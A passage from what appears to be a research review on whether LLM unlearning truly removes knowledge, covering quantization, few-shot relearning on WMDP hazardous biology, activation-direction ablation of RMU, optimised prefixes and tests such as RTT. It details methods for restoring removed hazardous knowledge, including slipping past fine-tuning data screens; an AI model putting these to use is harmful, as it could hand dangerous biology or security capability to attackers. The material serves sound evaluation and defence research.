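Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, which changes the weights without training them. Anyone with the weights can do it, with no biology texts and little skill. Many people do it just to run a model on cheaper hardware, so they could restore removed knowledge by accident.

The simplest form of quantization rounds every weight $w$ in a block to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

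$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a block whose largest weight is 200. At 4 bits the step size is 25, so every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step size is about 1.56. If unlearning shifted every weight by 1 and the weights were spread evenly, about 4% would cross a rounding boundary at 4 bits, compared with 64% at 8 bits. The rest would round to the same values as before unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that when enough weights round to the same values, the compressed unlearned model becomes nearly identical to the compressed original.

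Unlearning usually changes weights only slightly, because larger changes make the model less useful. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B was trained with a peak rate 30 times as high.

The experiments used models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels through fine-tuning. After unlearning with methods that protected utility, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. One test scored how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text. Unlearning reduced that score from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit compression raised it again to 75.6. A reference model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 after it. Compression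 only rounds the weights, which can't add knowledge of the novels, so the text must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

These were recently learned news stories and novels, and hazardous biology learned during pretraining may behave differently. The result also depends on the unlearning method. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits for its own method, on either the same kind of benchmark or WMDP. Zhang and colleagues found that larger changes to the weights can survive rounding. They repeated the Harry Potter test with a learning rate ten times as high and changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. The score then stayed at about 16 after 4-bit compression. But the compressed model scored only 35.5 on questions about material it was supposed to keep, compared with 51.3 under the original procedure.

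### Comparing the routes on one model

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared several of these routes on Yi-6B. They first gave the model 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set). The forget set came from research-paper abstracts and computer code. The table shows accuracy on the forget set, in percent.

| Recovery attempt | Accuracy |
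|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 78.90 |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 0.00 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.00 |
| Five examples from the forget set | 0.01 |
| Paraphrased inputs | 0.03 |
| Fixed jailbreak prefix | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21 |

An evaluator who tried only prompts and compression would have reported complete removal. Fine-tuning on the forget set could have taught the model the material again, but fine-tuning on the same amount of unrelated text also raised accuracy to 65.66%. Much of what the model needed to answer was evidently still in its weights.

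This is an extreme case, though, because unlearning had wrecked the model. Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when accuracy on the retain set collapses too. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 39.6% to zero. Prompts can't recover much from a model that can barely answer anything, whatever its weights contain. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing with compression. After gradient ascent with nothing to protect utility, the model still scored zero on everything when compressed to 4 bits. Prompts might do much better against an unlearned model that is good enough to release, as they did against NPO and UNDIAL.

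### Why a failed prompt attack proves little

If a prompt draws out correct answers that it does not contain, the knowledge is still in the model. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens. Jang and colleagues' main experiment on ELM-treated Zephyr-7B used 17 rewordings. Without the one that used Hindi filler, their best result would have been about 40% instead of 57%, and ELM would have looked considerably safer.

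A prompt-only test suits a hosted model better because prompts are normally all that outsiders can use. The operator can also limit the number of attempts and respond when a new attack appears. Sondej and colleagues point out that outsiders are no longer limited to prompts if the service lets customers fine-tune the model. Someone with downloaded weights can search for prompts in private for as long as they like and switch to fine-tuning if the search fails. Testing only fine-tuning is not enough either, because Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that refusal defences built to resist fine-tuning can fail against simpler methods.

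Prompt tests can still inform a decision to release weights. They require few resources, and one clear leak is enough to reject a claim that the knowledge is gone. They also show what people can get from the model if they download it and only ask it questions. A developer should run the same prompts on 4-bit copies, because many of these people may never use any other version.

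## How little fine-tuning, and on how closely related data, brings the knowledge back?

When prompts and compression fail to bring the knowledge back, the least demanding kind of fine-tuning to try is few-shot relearning, which uses a handful of examples or a few dozen training steps. How serious a recovery is depends largely on the training data. Recovery from distantly related material, such as a textbook or some Wikipedia articles, is a more serious failure than recovery from the removed documents, because a person who already has those documents gains less from the model.

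### Five abstracts from the forget set

The best-known result comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), who attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Their attacker can change the weights and activations, which is more access than RMU's designers had assumed. For comparison, they applied NPO to one copy of the same starting model and trained another to refuse questions about hazardous biology, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 examples, making three passes with one example per step, so five examples meant 15 steps.

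The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent. The original model scored 64.4%, and the five-example column gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | 5 forget-set examples | 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

For RMU, fine-tuning on five abstracts of research papers in the forget set restored 94% of the lost accuracy. The model answered about 410 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, far more answers than five abstracts could supply. General ability did not suffer, with MMLU at 58.0% after the attack. On the computer-security questions, the same attack raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 41.7%, close to the original model's 42.6%.

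NPO resisted fine-tuning better, but it had already done more damage to general performance, lowering MMLU to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU. Refusal training weakened less than RMU did, so Łucki and colleagues question whether unlearning offers any advantage over refusal training. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the NPO and DPO models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, while the RMU model was fine-tuned on plain text.

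A stricter test withholds the part of the forget set that the attacker wants to recover. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, directly or through a company's fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. They unlearned Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a sample of the same material that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". They also ran the test on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, withholding everything that mentioned one chosen book by each author.

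Fine-tuning brought back the missing names and titles in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light. Hu and colleagues report that the fine-tuning text alone was not enough to infer the missing words. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, recovery declined after about 40 relearning steps, so an evaluator who measured only at the end of a long run could miss the earlier recovery.

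### Public articles on the same subject

An attacker interested in hazardous biology may not have any of the forget set, but can easily find public articles on related subjects. To imitate such an attacker, Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, found online articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them. They made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any evaluation question.

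They then tested the models on 70 randomly chosen WMDP questions with the answer options removed. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. LoRA-based unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the average to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the average fell to 1, the lowest possible score, and rose to 5.08 after relearning.

These ratings probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The unlearned models often wrote near-gibberish, and fine-tuning on any clear prose could make their sentences readable again. A fluent answer that addresses the question might get a good rating even if its facts are wrong. The experiment shows that fine-tuning got the models to discuss the subject again, but it is weaker evidence that their answers were accurate.

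Hu and colleagues easily restored the RMU model's performance on multiple-choice questions but could not get the model to complete sentences properly. Relearning worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered. The 62.4% in the table above comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may overstate how useful that model was to an attacker.

### General biology, unrelated text and placeholder Latin

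The ten retain-set examples in the first experiment were general biology papers. They belong to the same broad field as the forget set, though Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated because the two sets do not overlap. RMU had also removed Zephyr-7B's ordinary virology knowledge, so general biology papers probably trigger some of the same scrambling, which training on them would then directly counteract. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

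Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to compare degrees of relatedness more systematically. For WMDP, the highly relevant text is the set of GPT-written paragraphs from the earlier study, the moderately relevant text covers college biology, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin placeholder text. For RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people, the three levels are text about films and celebrities, text about car brands, and Lorem Ipsum again.

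BLUR compares a model's answer $a$ with the original model's answer $a_0$ to the same question:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common sequence of } a_0 \text{ and } a}{\text{length of } a_0}$$

A score of 100% in the table means that everything in the original answer reappears in the same order. The score does not depend on whether the original answer was right.

| Benchmark and method | Unlearned | High relevance | Medium | Lorem Ipsum |
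|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 12.2 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| WMDP, NPO | 8.0 | 26.1 | 16.9 | 14.6 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 21.2 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 18.3 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| RWKU, NPO | 10.9 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 9.6 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 30.1 | 32.6 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that relearning raises the score in every case, and by more when the text is more relevant. The WMDP results fit this conclusion, but relearning on Lorem Ipsum lowered the RWKU score for all three methods. Text about cars worked almost as well as text about celebrities, and slightly better against NPO.

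Using more text can also make up for using less relevant text. Xu and colleagues varied both relevance and quantity on the Yi-6B model after gradient ascent had reduced its forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to zero. The table shows forget-set accuracy after relearning and gives the amount of text as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
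| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

Fine-tuning on a small sample of the forget set restored more accuracy than fine-tuning on six times as much retain-set text. With enough text of any kind, though, an attacker recovered most of the accuracy. This model had lost nearly all its abilities, so part of the improvement from unrelated text must be general language ability returning. That loss may also explain why 10% of the retain set had no effect here, while ten biology papers were enough against RMU, which had left most of the model working.

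### Shared sentence structure

An experiment with made-up lists of names gave an early hint that more than topic matters. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Fine-tuning on the original lists, cut off at "Anthony", brought "Mark" back in every case. Lists of female names brought it back in 20% of cases, and gibberish in only 9%. Even Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought it back in only 9%.

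Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure drives recovery more than a shared topic does. They first point out that BLUR's comparison is flawed because its three sets of text differ in size and each model trained on its set for a fixed number of passes, so larger sets produced more updates. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, medium-relevance text often worked nearly as well as highly relevant text, and so did Lorem Ipsum on the Harry Potter benchmark.

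Their main experiment separates topic from structure on TOFU. The questions to recover ask for an author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth. One relearning set asks other things about the same authors, such as their genre or awards. The other asks for full names, but of different authors. To measure similarity between two texts $s_1$ and $s_2$, they count the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

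$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Fine-tuning on name questions about other authors restored 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors as the target questions restored none after 47 steps, although the training questions often contained the names the model was supposed to recall. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the first set and 0.23 for the second. The forget set covers only ten authors, so the percentages are coarse, but the contrast is large. Neither set taught the answers by itself, since a retrained reference model recovered no names after fine-tuning on either.

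Yoon and colleagues found a similar result for real pretraining knowledge. They used gradient ascent to remove Harry Potter trivia from Llama-2-7B, then tested the model on ten questions. Fine-tuning it on descriptions of the characters had little effect, even though the descriptions fully or partly answered five of the questions. Fine-tuning on trivia about other fictional worlds, phrased like the target questions, sharply raised the ratings of its answers, sometimes to the original model's level or above.

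The evidence on hazardous biology is weaker. In BLUR's WMDP sets, the text most relevant to the topic is also the most similar in structure, so those results cannot separate the effects of topic and structure. Yoon and colleagues also tested five questions about enzymes discussed in one review article from the WMDP forget set. They copied the article's key sentences and replaced the answers with nonsense words. Training on these sentences restored nearly all the lost performance after about 24 steps, while training on nonsense questions phrased like the test questions restored much less. But the copied sentences still named one of the enzymes and its variants, so they shared the article's topic as well as its structure.

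Sentence structure probably matters most when the forget set repeats a few fixed phrases, as TOFU's does. Research papers are more varied, and topic may matter more for them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on text about a harmless subject is a weak attack. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data for dangerous topics could still let through data that restores the removed knowledge.

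### Why a few examples can undo so much

The results suggest that many unlearning methods leave the facts in place and add a shared block that stops the model from using them. Training that weakens the block would then make all the facts available again at once, including those that the training text never mentions. If unlearning had erased hundreds of facts separately, training on five abstracts could not bring them all back.

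RMU is the clearest example. Łucki and colleagues found that once a prompt contains a hazardous term, RMU distorts the activations for every later token. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models and identified one direction of distortion in each layer. Removing those directions while the model ran, with no training, brought accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Removing them in only the three layers that RMU had altered was enough to recover all the knowledge. Without the original model for comparison, they still reached 54.6% accuracy.

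Łucki and colleagues got similar results in other ways. Deleting the 0.9% of weights most specific to hazardous text raised RMU's accuracy to 54.0%, and an optimised prefix raised it to 53.9% without changing the model. The prefix search had failed in RMU's original evaluation, but it worked once they adapted it to stop the model from recognising the hazardous subject.

Gradient-based unlearning can be shallow in a different way. Yoon and colleagues split TOFU answers into a template, such as "The author's full name is", and the name itself. Gradient ascent made the template much less likely but affected the name less. When they supplied the opening words, the unlearned model produced the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' names restores the template, and the model then produces the forgotten name again.

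Xu and colleagues give a more general explanation. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\delta$ a small change to them. The log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then changes approximately as follows:

$$\log p(y\mid x;\theta+\delta)\approx \log p(y\mid x;\theta)+\nabla_\theta \log p(y\mid x;\theta)^\top\delta$$

If an answer is highly sensitive to the model's weights, as measured by the gradient, a tiny change to those weights can make the right answer very unlikely. This is particularly so in the last layers, where the change leaves the earlier layers representing the subject as before. A similarly small change in the opposite direction restores the right answer. After a single unlearning request on Yi-6B, accuracy on the forget set fell, but the internal representations in every layer remained almost identical to the original model's.

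Larger changes to a model are harder to reverse but tend to destroy it. In Xu and colleagues' most aggressive gradient-ascent run, which used 100 requests at a high learning rate, accuracy reached only 2.1% even after relearning on the whole forget set. Accuracy on the retain set was also only 1.8%, so the model had become useless.

Under the shared-block account, some facts can still return more easily than others. In the experiment with lists of names, Hu, Fu and colleagues varied how often "Anthony Mark" appeared in the original training text. After 17 relearning steps, the pair returned in every case when it had appeared seven times, in 23% of cases when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. Relearning one piece of information may therefore bring back mainly what the model had firmly connected with it.

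### Different data exposes different weaknesses

Unlearning methods block knowledge in different ways, so no single relearning set is the right test for all of them. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares twelve methods on WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It distinguishes in-domain relearning, which uses part of the forget set, from out-of-domain fine-tuning, which adapts the model to an unrelated task.

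Methods that push the model's predictions away from the original's, such as NPO, generally resisted in-domain relearning on forget-set examples better, while methods that disrupt internal representations, such as RMU, better resisted out-of-domain fine-tuning on harmless tasks. A developer who ran only one of these tests would tend to prefer the group that does better on it.

The first half of this pattern agrees with the 2024 results, where fine-tuning on five forget-set examples restored 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only about half of what NPO had removed. The second half is consistent with RMU's collapse after fine-tuning on ten general biology papers, because those papers were much closer to the forget set than an unrelated task would be.

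It is less clear whether models that resist prompt attacks also resist fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found that models that resisted jailbreaks also tended to resist in-domain relearning. Che and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy within 16 fine-tuning steps. In their experiments, resistance to prompt attacks was correlated with resistance to benign fine-tuning but poorly predicted resistance to fine-tuning on biology papers. Che and colleagues scored only multiple-choice answers, while Fan and colleagues also scored free-form ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

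The attacker's choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may also matter. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning, but their LoRA runs used a learning rate 50 times as high, so the difference may not be due to LoRA itself.

### Varying the wording of the forget set

If unlearning mostly suppresses fixed phrases, a developer can try varying the phrasing in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite TOFU's name questions in many forms, discarding any rewrite that changed the meaning or differed too little from the others. The rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forget set and the name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. They then applied gradient ascent to the varied questions.

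The attacker again trained on name questions about other authors for up to 47 steps. Forgotten names still came back quickly after 50 steps of unlearning on the original wording, but none came back after 50 steps on the varied wording. Supplying the opening words of the answer no longer helped recover them either, which suggests that unlearning on the varied wording suppressed the names themselves. It also did less damage to performance on the retain set, where the average of three measures was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the original wording. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

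This is a promising result against a narrow attacker. The relearning questions kept TOFU's original phrasing, which no longer matched what the model had unlearned. The experiment did not test an attacker who varies their own questions in the same way or uses some of the forget set. Invented authors are also an easy case because each fact is short and the developer knows every question that asks for it, whereas nobody can write out every way of asking about hazardous biology.

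### Changing only the most influential weights

Xu and colleagues tested another approach, WAGLE, which estimates how much each weight matters for the forget set and updates only the most influential ones. They combined it with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, for 50 unlearning requests. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on either retain-set text equivalent to 25 requests or unrelated text equivalent to 50. The table shows accuracy in percent before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

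| Model and relearning text | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, retain set | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |
| Yi-6B, unrelated | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unrelated | 78.3 → 48.5 → 53.2 | 63.0 → 56.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, unrelated | 76.4 → 42.6 → 49.8 | 63.5 → 53.5 → 56.2 |

Most of the lost accuracy on the forget set did not return, and the models kept most of their accuracy on the retain set. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", and the qualification is warranted, partly because the attacker in the first row had little text. In their earlier experiment with plain gradient ascent, retain-set text equal to 60% of the forget set's size restored accuracy to only 45%, while text equal to its full size restored it to 76%. More text might have restored more accuracy here too.

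The rows with unrelated text are stronger evidence, because the attacker had as much text as the developer had used for unlearning. But these runs did not test an attacker who has forget-set examples. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Such an attacker is hard to rule out for hazardous biology, because WMDP's own forget set consists of research papers. Unlearning was also incomplete before the attack, as the models still answered 28% to 49% of the forget set correctly, and their accuracy on the retain set fell by 6 to 14 points.

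## Does relearning reveal hidden knowledge or teach it anew?

A model that regains its accuracy after fine-tuning may have recovered hidden knowledge or learned the material again. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who already has the removed documents, but it matters a great deal to a developer who claims the knowledge is gone and to anyone asking what a person without the documents could get out of the weights.

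Hu, Fu and colleagues dealt with this problem by checking that their fine-tuning text did not give away the missing words. Other researchers have built a control into the experiment, either by testing on facts unrelated to the training facts or by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger call their test Retraining on T, or RTT. It needs a list of independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one would not help anyone guess the last. The evaluator divides the list at random into two sets, T and V, and unlearns both. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T, and the evaluator tests it on V. If T contains no information about V, any knowledge of V must have been in the weights before retraining. Training on T can still bring that knowledge out if unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way.

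Under their definition of complete removal, the final weights share no information with the true answer, or $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$. Deeb and Roger treat accuracy on V as a rough guide to this quantity. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, makes the connection more exact. Suppose each question has four equally likely options and the model answers a share $a$ of them correctly, where $a$ is at least 0.25. The model must then have, on average, at least this many bits of information about each answer:

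$$b(a) = 2 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a) - (1-a)\log_2 3$$

Knowing the answer to a four-option question for certain takes 2 bits of information. The formula gives zero bits at 25% accuracy and 0.46 bits at 63%. If T supplied none of that information, it came from the weights.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining. The first, Years, covers the dates of 20th-century events. The second consists of MMLU questions, sorted by subject into ten largely unrelated groups. The third is a reduced version of WMDP. The original contains near-duplicates and questions that test a skill rather than a fact, so Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and computer-security questions down to 785.

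Each test used five splits of 157 facts each, four for training (628 facts) and one for testing. Unlearning used plain sentences, while RTT and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so suppressing one format would not be enough. Deeb and Roger tried GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For RTT, they tried six learning rates with six passes through T at each, kept the best result and averaged over two choices of V.

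They report the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The original model also goes through RTT because practice on T might improve any model's answers, for instance by familiarising it with the format.

Suppose the original model answers 110 of the 157 questions in V correctly after RTT, or 70%. The unlearned model answers 47 correctly before RTT (30%) and 99 afterwards (63%). The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%. Training on unrelated facts brought back 52 answers, so the drop to 30% that the developer reported was mostly suppression.

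For all three methods and all three sets of pretraining facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%. The scale does not start at zero, however. In the example, a model that had lost everything and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. If we subtract the 25% due to guessing from both accuracies, the 90% becomes 84%. Both versions support the conclusion that most of the knowledge survived.

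The need to preserve the model's other abilities doesn't fully explain why unlearning failed. On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after RTT.

This threat model generously gives the attacker four fifths of the removed facts, which few real attackers would have. But the test is meant to show whether the remaining fifth is still in the weights, and the extra data helps because it allows a much longer attack than five abstracts would, without teaching the model the answers.

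### What a failed recovery can mean

RTT is useful only if it can find knowledge that is still in the model. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model with hidden knowledge. They invented random names and birth years and trained only the first half of the model's layers on them, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. The first half of the model had not changed, so the information was still in it. RTT quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

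The method could still miss knowledge that remains in the model. If unlearning blocked each fact in a separate part of the network, unblocking the facts in T might not unblock those in V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low score on V does not guarantee removal.

A model can also score low because it is broken, as with TAR. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, relearning raised average accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer-security questions by 27 points for an RMU model and by 30 for a variant called Adaptive RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little accuracy.

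### Facts that fine-tuning added

Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on randomly generated birthdays that the model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning, with very different results. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and training on false answers had rates below 35%. Since no model can score above 100%, their accuracy on V must also have been below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same training on T, so the results for these two methods were close to what we would expect if the knowledge were absent.

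A developer who tested GradDiff only on invented birthdays would therefore conclude that it removes knowledge, although it failed on every set of pretraining facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can easily reverse. This explanation is tentative because the birthdays were the only fine-tuned facts they tested. But many unlearning benchmarks also test fine-tuned facts, including TOFU, which uses invented authors that a model can learn about only through extra training.

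Yoon and colleagues showed that invented facts can be hard to remove, using the names of the fictional authors in TOFU. They counted an answer only if it contained the exact full name, which a model could hardly produce by guessing. A method that fails on invented facts therefore has a real weakness, but success on them is only weak evidence that it can remove knowledge from pretraining.

The birthday experiment also shows how sensitive these tests are to their data. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and RTT recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names, and most of the recovery disappeared for GradDiff and training on false answers.

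### Newer methods that do better

Some recent methods pass the test on pretraining facts too. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RTT to Llama-3.1-8B, again with 80% of the facts in T and 20% in V. The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten facts before and after the attack. The MMLU column comes from the biology runs.

| Method | Biology | Computer security | Years | MMLU |
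|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 64.5 |

MLP Breaking changes the output of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that probably store much of its factual knowledge. CIR and MCU (Minor Component Unlearning) both try to make unlearning harder to reverse. A model's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, which many different texts share. Relearning easily reverses those changes, often by more than 90%. CIR filters the shared directions out of each weight update,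 and MCU leaves them out of the unlearning loss.

Their simplified theory gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$:

$$R_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps, and $c$ is a constant. When an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

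The formula alone also implies that a long enough attack would reverse everything. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because the training signals along the minor directions differ from text to text and cancel out. Their results fit that argument, but they would also fit if the knowledge were still there and returning very slowly. Biology accuracy after the attack also depended on the number of directions removed, and was 36.7% with two removed and 26.4% with eight.

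*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports similar resistance for its own method, JensUn. After training on two of the forget set's five topics, the model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found the more familiar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where training on 10% or 30% of the forget set substantially restored the rest. The examples in that test did not overlap, but they may not have been independent, since two different questions can depend on the same knowledge.

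### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Many subjects do not divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where practice on one half of a skill improves the other half. For such subjects, an evaluator can compare the unlearned model with a reference model retrained like the original but without the forget set, applying the same relearning attack to both. The reference model's gains must come from the attack, so only the unlearned model's additional gain points to hidden knowledge.

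Training such a reference for a large language model usually costs too much, so Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, worked with small image classifiers that took about three hours to train. They trained their main model to sort 50,000 pictures into ten categories, then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes.

The experiment uses aeroplanes that are unusual for their category. This is essential because the reference model can recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture. Its accuracy on typical pictures is nearly perfect, so a relearning attack would have nothing to restore. On unusual pictures, it is right slightly less than half the time.

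Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, about the same as the reference model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models and the reference model on the retain set alone, which contained none of those pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for methods including SCRUB and random relabelling, but stayed at about 50% for the reference model. Fine-tuning on the retain set evidently did not teach a model to recognise those pictures, so the unlearned models must have kept something from their original training.

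A common privacy test would not have detected this. The test predicts whether a given picture was in the training data, and random guessing would score 50%. It scored 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference model, so SCRUB appeared to have removed all traces.

The gap was smaller but in the same direction on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. Fine-tuning on retained pictures raised SCRUB's accuracy on the forgotten ones from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the reference model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. Without the reference model, a reader might have thought SCRUB's 85.7% reflected how hard the pictures naturally were.

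The attacker's data mattered here too. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set, which the model had seen in training, with new pictures of the same kinds, the attack recovered less of the lost accuracy.

### How far the weights have moved

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for something in the weights that would predict which models recover. The simpler of their two measures is the distance between the original weights $\theta_P$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_U$:

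$$\lVert \theta_U-\theta_P\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{U,i}-\theta_{P,i})^2}$$

Methods that moved the weights further from their starting values were generally harder to reverse. SCRUB and random relabelling, which left the weights close to those values, were among the easiest to reverse.

The other measure, linear mode connectivity, follows a straight line from one model to the other. At each point on the line, a mixed model has the weights

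$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_P+\alpha\,\theta_U$$

with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Between the original model and the reference model, accuracy collapses partway along the line and then returns, so the two are separate solutions with a barrier between them. Between the original and the SCRUB model there is no such barrier. Unlearning had made only a small detour from the original solution, and a little fine-tuning was enough to lead back to it.

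The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the size of the barrier did. One method deliberately created a large barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

Siddiqui and colleagues turned this finding into a defence by adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. After a hundred passes of repair, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 45.8%, and the attack raised it to 58.6%. The defence also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. After the attack, its accuracy on new pictures was 89.6%, compared with 92.8% for a model treated with a gentler method. That model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures had risen to 66.1%.

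However, a large distance does not prove removal, because Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef can move the weights very far without changing any of the model's answers. Distance is a useful warning sign for methods that aren't designed to increase it, but a developer could easily inflate it.

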